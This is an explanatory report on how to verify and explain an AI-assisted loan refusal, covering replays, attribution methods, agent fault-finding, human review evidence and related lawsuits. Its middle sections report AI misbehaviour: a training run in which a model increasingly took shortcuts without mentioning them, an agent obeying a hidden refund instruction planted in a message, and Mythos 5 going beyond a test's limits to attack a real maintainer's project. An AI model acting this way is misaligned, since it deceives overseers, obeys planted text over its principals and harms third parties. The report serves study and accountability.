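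Song tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the ordinary calculation. With the default settings, though, a provider could skip just under half of the work or replace just under half of the tokens and still pass. That may be enough to deter providers from switching models to save money, but it is much too loose when two digits decide whether someone gets a loan. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) makes a similar trade-off. Its provider needs only 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the full calculation, but each proof opens the values along one path through the network and leaves the rest unchecked.

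None of these methods checks whether the input was correct. If the system misread the applicant's salary as €320, a valid proof would still confirm that the right model had produced 54 from that figure.

### When parts of the system have gone

The hardest part of a replay is often rebuilding the old system. Developers retire models because it is expensive to keep many of them running. For example, Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* dates that model's retirement to 5 January 2026, so a lender that used it in December 2025 could not have counted on ordinary access to it a few weeks later.

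In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" (quoted in Haggstrom, *On model weight preservation*). This matters because nobody can replay a model whose weights are gone. But keeping the weights does not give a customer the right to a test run years later, and weights alone don't restore the server software or the hardware. A lender that may need a replay should have a retention period and a right to test runs written into its contract with every supplier.

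If the model is open, the software company can keep its own copy. A model with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 64 GB, which costs less than €2 a month to store at the price of €0.03 per gigabyte assumed earlier.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. To detect this, the lender could send the same 50 invented applications every morning and save the scores. A sudden shift in all of them would reveal an update, even an unannounced one, though small changes may only be rounding. A replay through a different hosting company could also fail, even with the right model name. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation of firms offering the open model Kimi K2, in which some firms' versions were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to a reference version in how they used outside tools.

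Retrieved documents and outside tools cause similar problems. If the system searches a database before scoring, a new search in December may return different documents, so the replay should use the ones saved in March. For an agent, the tester can replace each outside tool with a stand-in that returns the recorded response. This works even if the tool has shut down, and it avoids connecting the replay to live systems, which might send the applicant a second refusal. The tester should also set the system's clock to March, in case the model compares the current date with the dates on her bank statements.

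Stand-ins that return recorded responses work only while the agent repeats its original requests. If it requests twelve months of data from the income service but requested six in March, the stand-in has no recorded response to return. The tester should then stop the replay and note the step where it diverged. Making up a response would turn the replay into a different experiment, closer to changing the input to find out what caused the result.

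### Reading the result

Re-running a language model supports the record if the output matches, but a different output does not refute it. If each token in a 100-token summary had an independent 98 per cent chance of matching, the whole summary would match only about 13 per cent of the time, even with an accurate record. Real tokens aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a changed sentence need not alarm a lender.

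Some matches are stronger evidence than others. If the lender kept only the word "refused", and the system refuses seven applicants in ten, a second refusal is weak evidence that the same system made the decision, because many other models would have refused her too. An identical 100-token summary is unlikely to be a coincidence. It still would not rule out fraud, since someone could have altered the input in December, run the system, and put the new output in the record, and the replay would match perfectly. Only evidence fixed in March, such as a time-stamped hash of the input, can rule this out.

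A single replay also shows little about the effect of chance. The tester should first run the system with the recorded seed to check the record, then run it many times with new seeds to see how much the answers vary. The table shows how the lender might interpret 200 runs with new seeds if its cut-off is 60.

| Result of 200 runs | Reading |
|---|---|
| All 200 score below 60 | Chance probably played little part: the true approval rate is likely below 1.5 per cent |
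| 187 below 60, 13 at 60 or above | Refusal was the usual result, but roughly 4 to 11 per cent of runs would have approved her |
| 108 below 60, 92 at 60 or above | The refusal was close to a coin toss |
| None below 60 | The record may be wrong, or the replay may differ from the system in force in March |

The third result would be awkward for the lender even if its records were perfect. The lender could prove that the system had produced 54, but the applicant could fairly answer that another run a minute later might have given her the loan. The fourth result is the only one in the table where differing replays seriously count against the record. The lender should check the model version, settings and saved documents before drawing a conclusion.

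The test conditions can hide some of the variation. At temperature zero, 200 runs on an idle machine may all give 54 only because the batch size never changes. To find out whether server load could have affected the result, the tester has to run the application alongside varying numbers of other requests.

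## Establishing why the system gave that output

A replay can confirm that the lender's system gave the applicant 54, but not why she didn't get 64. People usually answer that question with a stated reason, such as "her income was too low", which is weaker evidence than a recorded output. A log can show that the system produced the score and that it wrote the words "income too low". But if low income caused the score, a higher income would have changed it, and no log of a single run can show that.

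To get reasons, the lender can run a separate program that estimates how much each factor counted, read the reasoning a language model wrote before its answer, or ask the model later.

### Attribution scores

An attribution score is a number for how far one factor raised or lowered an output. The best-known method, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The program starts with a comparison applicant, swaps in the real applicant's factors one at a time, and notes how far the score moves at each swap. The movement can depend on the order, so the program averages over all the orders:

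φᵢ = average of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here φᵢ is the score for factor i, S is the set of factors already swapped in, and v is the system's output.

Suppose the lender used a simple rule that gives a typical applicant 70. It deducts 6 for a low income and a single 10 if the credit file lists an unpaid debt, the bank statements show an overdraft, or both. The applicant has all three problems, so she gets 70 − 6 − 10 = 54. In half of the orders in which the factors can be added, the debt comes before the overdraft and accounts for the whole 10 points. In the other half it adds nothing. SHAP therefore gives the debt and the overdraft −5 each. The table compares this with two simpler methods.

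| Factor | Give a typical applicant only this problem | SHAP | Remove only this problem from her file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low recorded income | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Unpaid debt | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Overdraft | −10 | −5 | 0 |

All three columns are correct. A lender using the first method would tell her that the debt counted more than her income, and a lender using the last method would tell her that the debt made no difference. The last column is the most useful if she wants to know which single correction would have got her the loan. Correcting her income brings her up to the cut-off of 60, while deleting the debt leaves her at 54. But the last column would mislead a regulator who wants to know what the system penalises.

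The SHAP result also depends on the comparison applicant. If that person already has an overdraft, the starting score is 60 and the debt gets a SHAP value of zero. The lender usually chooses the comparison applicant, so it should say whom it chose and why.

Methods also disagree on real data. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four datasets and found that the methods often differed over which factors mattered most. The data scientists interviewed for the paper tended to settle such conflicts with rules of thumb. Someone defending a decision could therefore pick the method that gives the least embarrassing answer. To prevent this, the lender should choose a method before anyone sees the results.

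### The model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The record from March might contain the sentence "A monthly income of €320 is far too low for this loan." This is better evidence than most explanations because the model wrote it before the score and then used it as part of the input for the score. An investigator can also use it to decide where to look for a misread figure. But the written reasoning may not include everything that affected the answer.

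Early evidence came from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so a complete account of its reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, and the percentages don't carry over to current ones. The design is still useful because the researchers planted the influence themselves, so they didn't need to trust the model's stated reasoning to know it was there.

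*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looks for the same problem without planting anything. Its researchers asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes argued plausibly for "yes" both times, which suggests that they leaned towards an answer and produced reasons to fit it. A lender could ask the system whether the applicant's file is stronger than an approved applicant's, and then ask the reverse.

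Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways of scoring well in training without properly doing the task, had accidentally reached a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words to do with shortcuts became 61 per cent rarer in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

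Somebody reading only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. This compares only two runs, and the lender can't take 36.4 per cent as the rate for its own system. But the lender can't know how its supplier's model was trained, so it shouldn't treat a factor's absence from the reasoning as proof that the factor played no part. For instance, the applicant's pharmacy payments may have lowered her score even if the summary never mentions them.

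The lender may have only a summary of the reasoning, because some services don't return all of it. The lender should note in the decision record whether it has the full reasoning or a summary.

### Asking the system afterwards

If the lender asks the model in December why it refused the loan, the model generates a plausible account of how the file might have led to the refusal. It has no record of the calculation it did in March unless someone saved its reasoning and includes it in the question, and even then it is interpreting a document, as any other reader would.

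Asking another model to find the fault has not worked well. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a 2025 benchmark, Who&When, in which language models had to name the step that caused an agent to fail. The best model was right about 14 per cent of the time. Newer models may do better, but their answers would still need testing.

A model's explanations of its own output are useful as suggestions. If an explanation cites the applicant's income, the lender can change the income and see whether the score changes.

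### Changing one factor and comparing the rates

A counterfactual test checks whether a particular factor affected the output. The tester runs the recorded case many times, changes that factor alone, runs the changed case the same number of times, and compares how often each version leads to a refusal. One run of each version is not enough, because chance alone can change a language model's answer.

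Suppose the lender still has the system in force and runs three versions of the file 200 times each. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the difference from the recorded file.

| Version of the file | Refusals in 200 runs | Rate | Fall in the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded, income €320 | 187 | 93.5% | |
| Income corrected to €3,200 | 46 | 23% | 70.5 points (64 to 77) |
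| Paid debt deleted | 179 | 89.5% | 4 points (−1.5 to 9.5) |

For the income, the calculation is

0.935 − 0.23 ± 1.96 × √(0.935 × 0.065/200 + 0.23 × 0.77/200) = 0.705 ± 0.068

The misread income clearly mattered. The interval for the debt includes zero, so the debt may have had a small effect or none. Running each version about 1,500 times would narrow that interval to roughly two points either side, if the question were important enough to justify that many runs.

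The test can't show what would have happened that morning in March, because the system would still have refused 23 per cent of the time with the right income. It does suggest that at most 46 of the 187 refusals would have happened anyway, so at least 141, or about 75 per cent, depended on the misread figure. This estimate has a margin of error, but it is much more informative than "income was a factor".

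A tester who tries to change one fact can easily change others by accident, or change that fact in only some of the places it appears. The applicant's salary, for example, appears on her form, in her bank statements and in the figures the system extracted. If the tester corrects only one of these, the file contradicts itself, and the system might refuse her for that reason. Changing her name to test for discrimination may also change what the model infers about her age or nationality.

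Testing factors one at a time can also miss a cause. Under the simple rule described earlier, removing only the debt changes nothing because the overdraft still triggers the deduction, and removing only the overdraft changes nothing because the debt still triggers it. The 10-point deduction disappears only when the tester removes both. But a tester who tries twenty irrelevant factors should expect about one to look important by chance at the 95 per cent level. The two sides should therefore agree on a short list of changes before the runs start.

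The same approach works on the written reasoning. The tester can replace "€320" with "€3,200" in the saved reasoning, leave the rest of the file alone, and let the model finish. If the refusals stop, the score depended on that sentence. Otherwise, the sentence may have had little effect on the score.

### Agents that act in many steps

With an agent, the question is usually which step went wrong. The agent often decides on a harmful action in an earlier step than the one that carries it out. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent checks the order, decides on a refund, pays it, and then sends the customer a courteous message. The cause is the step before the payment, where the agent decided on the refund.

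Causal Agent Replay, Shah's open-source tool, restores the exact state before a step in an agent's run and intervenes there. It can rerun the model's decision, force a particular action, replace a tool's reply, edit the history, or switch to another model. It then runs the agent from that point many times and reports how often the bad outcome recurs, with a confidence interval.

Suppose the lender's agent refused the applicant after an income service returned a figure for only part of the year. The tester makes the agent redo each step 100 times.

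| Step at which the agent decides again | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the credit file | 41 |
| 2. Ask the service for her income | 40 |
| 3. Accept the part-year figure | 38 |
| 4. Enter the refusal | 100 |

Redoing step 1 also makes the agent redo every later step, including step 3, so steps 1 to 3 look equally important. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference, which he calls the point of commitment. Here it is step 3, where deciding again lowers the refusal rate to 38 per cent, with an interval of about 29 to 48, while deciding again at step 4 makes no clear difference. The tester could then replace the service's reply with a full-year figure to find out how much of the fault lies with the service.

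This rule doesn't work when two steps cause a failure only together, so the tool can also divide the responsibility with Shapley values. In one of Shah's tests, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. His figures correspond to each step going wrong 30 per cent of the time when the agent redoes it. Keeping both bad steps gives a failure rate of 1, keeping one gives 0.3, and keeping neither gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Each step's share is the average of what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

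½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and almost nothing for a third, irrelevant step.

All of this depends on restoring the recorded situation properly. To help check this, the tool reports an action-match rate, which is how often the agent's replayed actions match the recorded ones. A low rate may mean that the test concerns a different system from the one recorded, but it could also mean that the agent was originally almost as likely to choose other actions. The replayed actions matched exactly for a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed.

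Shah validated the method only on artificial cases where he had planted the cause. That was the right first test because he could check the answers against a known cause, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on a real dispute. The method also doesn't handle real tools with side effects, so the lender would still have to supply stand-ins for them.

### An investigation of a real incident

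The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has carried out this kind of inquiry on a real case. In July 2026 it was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a practice network with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

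The transcript seemed to explain the attack. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas" and treated them as simulated parts of the exercise. If that mistake caused the attack, clear evidence that the maintainer was a real person should have stopped it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how models responded when facts about their situation were clarified. When a task gets too long for a model to hold in full, the software replaces the history with a summary. The investigators produced such a summary just before a key event and added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was real and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue the task from the edited summary or asked it direct questions about the maintainer and the limits of the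 test. A simulator without internet access supplied the replies from outside tools. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, 225 for each model.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Its behaviour did not change, and it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications. When the investigators then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The samples are small, but the 95 per cent intervals are far apart, at roughly 87 to 100 per cent and 4 to 30 per cent.

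The clarifications changed the model's answers but not its actions, whereas the prohibition did change its actions. The model's stated belief about the maintainer was therefore a poor explanation of the attack. Nobody could have learned this by reading the transcript or questioning the model.

The answers also depended on the wording of the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that real people would be harmed. When the investigators asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between answer and action. If an investigator had asked only one of these questions, their conclusion about the other three models could have depended on which one they asked.

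Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the quality of the reasons by listing 15 arguments they considered plainly invalid and counting how often each appeared. One was that the surroundings must be fake because the date was 2026, though the model had come into use in June 2026. Every invalid argument they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion, so they suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task.

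That last step is an inference. The investigators think training may have rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but they had no access to the training process and call their evidence relatively indirect. They also relied on another model to classify the runs, and on the tested models' own text for much of the analysis.

The replay was also inexact, because the investigators replaced words in the original summary, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones in every version, including the one with no clarifications. This made the effect of the clarifications easier to measure, but it means they did not measure how much the original wording contributed to the attack in July, which is close to what an insurer or a court might want to know. A lender doing similar tests should include the unedited record as one of its versions.

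A comparison with newer models had a different problem. In 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind, Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60 per cent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 per cent. But the successor also suspected much more often that its conduct was being tested, so the investigators say they can't tell how much of the improvement is real. If the lender's supplier offers a better result from this year's model as proof that it has fixed a fault, the applicant's expert should ask what else changed.

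AISI could do all this because it had the full transcript, the model's complete reasoning, and a model it could still run. The applicant has none of these, and the lender may have only the transcript.

### The comparison with human reasons

One reply is that people make up their reasons afterwards too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. A loan officer who says in December that she refused the applicant because the applicant's income was too low may sincerely be doing the same thing.

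An officer's account of a decision and a model's account have the same status as evidence. Both are claims about causes, and the lender should check both against the records. It would be unfair to dismiss the model's reasons as after-the-fact stories while accepting the officer's without question.

But the officer was there, and she may remember that the bank statements wouldn't open that morning, which an investigator can confirm from the IT department's records. She can also lose her job for lying. A model questioned in December has only the text it receives to work from.

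The system is easier to examine than the officer in another respect. If the lender kept the system and the input, it can run the same file 200 times with one figure changed, paying only for the computing. The officer can't be tested this way because she would remember the earlier runs. When the lender can run this test, saying that people can't explain themselves either is a poor excuse for giving the applicant an untested reason.

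## Showing what the human reviewer saw and did

The lender can run its system again but can't repeat the loan officer's decision, so it has to establish what she did from the traces she left. It told the applicant by letter that a member of staff made the final decision. That factual claim needs its own evidence, and the log entry at 10:02 UTC proves only that somebody using the officer's account clicked "confirm".

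The lender could truthfully say that a person made the final decision even if the loan officer wanted to approve the loan and lacked the authority to do so. But only an officer who looked at the bank statements could have noticed the misread salary.

### What to record about the review

The table lists the evidence an investigator would want, with invented findings for the March refusal.

| Evidence | Finding | What stays open |
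|---|---|---|
| Screen as displayed | Score and summary in view, income figure one click away | Whether she read what was in view |
| Order and prominence | "54: REFUSE" in large red type at the top | How much the layout influenced her |
| Warnings | "Income differs from form", folded away under "Details" | Whether she would have acted on it |
| Pages opened | Summary, and page 1 of 12 of the bank statements | Whether she took in what she opened |
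| Time spent | File open for 50 seconds | How much of that time she spent on it |
| Edits | None | Whether she considered any |
| Authority | Can refuse any loan, but needs a manager to approve one over €10,000 against the score | Whether she would have asked |
| Targets and penalties | 30 files a day, and a talk with her manager if she overrides more than 5 per cent | Whether they affected this file |

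Stored data can give a misleading picture of what the reviewer saw. The lender's database held the correct bank statements all along, so a list of the documents "available to the reviewer" would suggest that she had everything she needed. Similarly, the software may log that it generated a warning, even though the officer would have had to open a menu to see it.

Evidence of the reviewer's authority and targets is usually outside the AI system, in job descriptions, bonus schemes and managers' emails. Managers revise these documents, so the lender should save the versions that applied in March. It should also record how much work an override (a decision that departs from the system's output) takes. The officer can refuse a €15,000 loan with one click but needs a manager's signature to grant it, which gives her a good reason not to override a refusal when she is busy, even though she is formally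 allowed to.

### Ways to capture the screen

The simplest method is to store an image of the screen when the officer clicks "confirm". At half a megabyte each, images for 20,000 decisions a year take up 10 GB. An image is easy to show to a judge, and nobody has to reconstruct the screen. But it shows only what was on the screen at that moment, so it would miss a page she had opened and closed a minute earlier. The image should also come from her own computer, because one made on the server might include a warning that was below the edge of her monitor.

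Alternatively, the lender can store the screen's template once and keep each applicant's data with the template's version number. This takes almost no extra space and lets an investigator search thousands of screens, for example to find every refusal where the warning was collapsed. However, the investigator sees a reconstruction, which can misplace or hide an item if the template, browser, window size or personal settings are wrong. The lender can test the method by taking some real screenshots each month and comparing them with reconstructions of the same screens.

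A session recording captures the whole review, including scrolling, page changes and pauses. Ten minutes of video at half a megabit per second takes 37.5 MB, so 20,000 reviews a year would take 750 GB, which costs little to store. The recording also captures any other customers' details and private messages that appear on the screen. Some recording tools hide text fields to prevent this, but in this dispute that could hide the income figure. Even a complete recording doesn't show where the officer was looking.

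For most lenders, the best mix is probably to keep the template and data for every decision, plus an image for each refusal. Session recordings seem justified only for small samples, or for decisions where a mistake could do much more harm than a refused loan.

### Who decided in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

The main question in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, is whether people made the decisions that an insurer said they made. Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry, gives the background in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private policy that provides the benefits of the US public health insurance for older people. UnitedHealthcare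 paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

An insurer's plan documents told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) recounts the plaintiffs' allegation that the insurer used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors. The program compares a patient with similar patients and estimates how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs say that employees had to follow its "rigid criteria" or risk losing their jobs.

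Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in February 2025 because federal Medicare law overrides most state law in this area. He let two contract claims continue because the court could decide them from the insurer's documents, without ruling on how much care any patient should have received. At that stage he had to assume the allegations were true, so he made no finding about who had made the coverage decisions.

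The lawsuit is best known for alleging that over 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed, which people often repeat as a 90 per cent error rate. But according to Potter, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, the reversals amount to about 0.18 per cent of all denials. Patients who appeal may well have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 90 per cent figure can't be applied to denials that weren't appealed. A reversal also doesn't show whether a doctor or a program caused the original denial.

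*Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives UnitedHealth Group's account of its review process. The company's subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. The company says these licensed doctors review each case individually and don't rely on nH Predict. Coordinators use the program to plan for a patient's discharge and to help choose the date of the next review, but the company says they set the schedule using their own clinical judgement.

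Both sides could be partly right. Suppose the program predicts a stay of 17 days, so the coordinator schedules a review for day 17. She is unsure whether the patient still needs the facility, and a medical director who has never seen the prediction denies further cover. A doctor made the decision, as promised, but without the program the review might have taken place on day 25, with different medical notes. To find out how much the program affected the decision, an investigator would need the prediction, a record of who opened it, the reason for the review date, and the screen the doctor used. The insurer's written declarations describe how its doctors work in general, so they can't establish what a doctor had on the screen in a particular case.

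Staff targets could also give the program influence. Potter cites reporting on internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected days, with possible discipline for staff who missed it. For a 20-day stay, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Coordinators had almost no room to disagree if the target applied to each patient, but if it applied to an average over hundreds of patients, they could let one stay longer and make up the difference elsewhere. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the complaint alleges that the company actually disciplined and dismissed employees who did not follow the model. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation about rigid criteria and threats in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

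### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with one question: whether it had used nH Predict in place of doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to split the case that way. On 9 March 2026, in an *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, she required the company to produce, among other things:

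- documents about the program's design, approval and use, including whether the company meant it to supplant doctors' decisions;
- evaluations, pay and disciplinary records of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care, back to November 2017;
- papers of the company's AI Review Board about nH Predict, and the names of the board's members;
- documents about projected savings on this care from the purchase of naviHealth;
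- the names of the staff who helped decide to issue notices ending cover for 300 members.

She did not require the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the program, because she wasn't persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. That seems reasonable if the question is whether doctors made the decisions, since even a simple program can take the decision away from a doctor. But it also means the plaintiffs can't use this material to run the program on Lokken's file with one fact changed.

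UnitedHealth objected to producing older documents because it began using nH Predict only in July 2019. Elkins ordered it to produce policies and training material from 2017 onwards, since a change in practice when it adopted the program could be circumstantial evidence. She cited a Senate report which found that the insurer's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The comparison is useful but can't isolate the program's effect, because UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

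The company missed the first deadline. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* quotes the company's lawyers on how hard it was to collect records "going back nearly nine years". Elkins's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) extended the schedule a second time, moving the last deadlines to 6 and 20 May. The names behind the 300 notices and one of the two sets of staff records were among the items still outstanding, so some of the evidence about people took longest to collect.

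No court has yet decided whether doctors or the program made the decisions. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the claims review they were promised. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that on 1 September Elkins let the company add a new defence. The plaintiffs' memorandum identifies this defence as the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally may not second-guess prices that a company has filed with a regulator. Elkins also moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose other new dates.

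Before that, Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of all affected members, and about 6 December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. Even on that timetable, a jury would be asking what a doctor had seen more than five years earlier, in 2022.

UnitedHealth has published an internal audit of its medical policies. According to *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026), the audit found minor problems with how the insurer develops the policies but did not evaluate how staff apply them. The audit is documented compliance, so however careful it was, it can't settle the question in *Lokken*.

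### Review times in Cigna's PxDx system

An older dispute concerns how long doctors spent reviewing claims. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna had a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to internal documents, they denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

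The average implies that the doctors spent 100 hours on the 300,000 denials. At that speed, 60,000 denials take 20 hours, so one person could easily do them in a month. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor who described submitting 50 denials in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds each. The time per claim in such batches is only a calculated average, because nobody looked at any one claim for 0.2 seconds.

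Two Cigna members sued over the system, called PxDx, in July 2023. They say the company failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that California's insurance rules require. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna replied that it uses technology to verify the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. The company called the lawsuit "highly questionable". *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed the case as pending in January, and Potter wrote in September that Cigna was still fighting it.

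Cigna's reply has some merit if the claims needed no medical judgement. If a policy never covers a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may learn nothing relevant from the patient's file. But then the accurate description is that people approved a rule and software applied it. If the insurer instead says that a doctor reviewed the claim, a review time of 1.2 seconds is strong evidence against that statement.

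Short times are more informative than long ones. A loan officer who had the file open for four seconds can't have read 12 pages of bank statements, but one who had it open for 40 minutes may have read them twice or been away from her desk. The lender should look at the whole spread of each officer's times, because an average of five minutes could come from a few long reviews and hundreds of instant ones.

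### Override rates and planted errors

Managers often cite the override rate as evidence that people are in charge. Suppose the lender's system recommends 14,000 refusals a year and officers overturn 28 of them, or 0.2 per cent. If the system is wrong in one refusal out of 500, it made 28 mistakes and the officers may have caught them all. If it is wrong in one out of 20, it made 700, and they caught at most 4 per cent. The override rate is the same in both cases, so a low rate could mean that the model is good or that the reviewers are passive.

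A high override rate is ambiguous too, because officers may be overturning correct refusals. The lender should count overrides in each direction separately and check how many turned out to be justified. It should also compare officers who handle similar files. If one overturns 3 per cent and another has overturned nothing in two years, the lender should look more closely at the second officer's files.

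A tester can distinguish between the two explanations by adding invented applications with known mistakes to the officers' normal work and counting how many of the mistakes they catch. Airports test their staff in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

Suppose the lender plants 20 applications in which the system has read the income as a tenth of the true figure, and the officers catch 6. The catch rate is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 12 to 54 per cent. Although the test is small, its result makes it hard to argue that the officers reliably notice such mistakes. The lender would need to plant about 320 errors to measure the rate to within about 5 percentage points.

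The result can also be used with the 28 overrides to estimate how many mistakes the officers missed. If all 28 corrected real mistakes, and the officers catch 30 per cent of such mistakes, the system made about 93 and the officers missed about 65. Given the interval from the test, the system's total could be from about 50 to 235. These estimates assume that the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones.

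The tester needs to plant correct applications as well, because an officer who questioned every file would catch all 20 errors. The errors should be rare, since people who find several in a morning start to look harder. The invented files need ordinary names so that nobody recognises them, and the software must stop the files before they reach the payment system. If the lender runs the test in December, it should use the screen from March, because a later redesign that put the income figure at the top could double the catch rate.

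At a catch rate of 30 per cent, a reviewer would probably have missed the misread salary, though none of this establishes what the officer did with the applicant's file. "An officer checked it" is therefore a weak answer unless the record contains something more specific, such as a note about her income.

### Experiments on deferring to AI advice

Recent experiments also give reason to doubt that a person with the final say will notice a system's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI, whose advice they were free to reject. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group in up to 90 per cent of cases.

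Training doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult correct advice from ChatGPT, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent on average and the second 73.3 per cent. Since both groups had an AI to consult, part of the gap could be because good advice helped the first group, rather than because bad advice harmed the second.

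*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) separates these effects in three experiments with 1,372 participants. The tasks were short reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and some participants could consult an AI assistant whose answers the experimenters had secretly made right or wrong. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong, than among people who had no assistant. In a later experiment, participants were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

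How much work it takes to disagree with the AI also seems to matter. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The lender's officer was in a similar position if she had to get a manager's signature for each override.

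These tasks were artificial, and none of the participants were loan officers who handle such files every day. An experienced officer might do better because she knows what a typical salary looks like, or worse because the system has been right the last 200 times. The experiments can't replace testing the lender's own staff with planted errors. But they suggest that the lender shouldn't assume that training and the authority to disagree keep its officers alert.

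### The strike on a school in Minab

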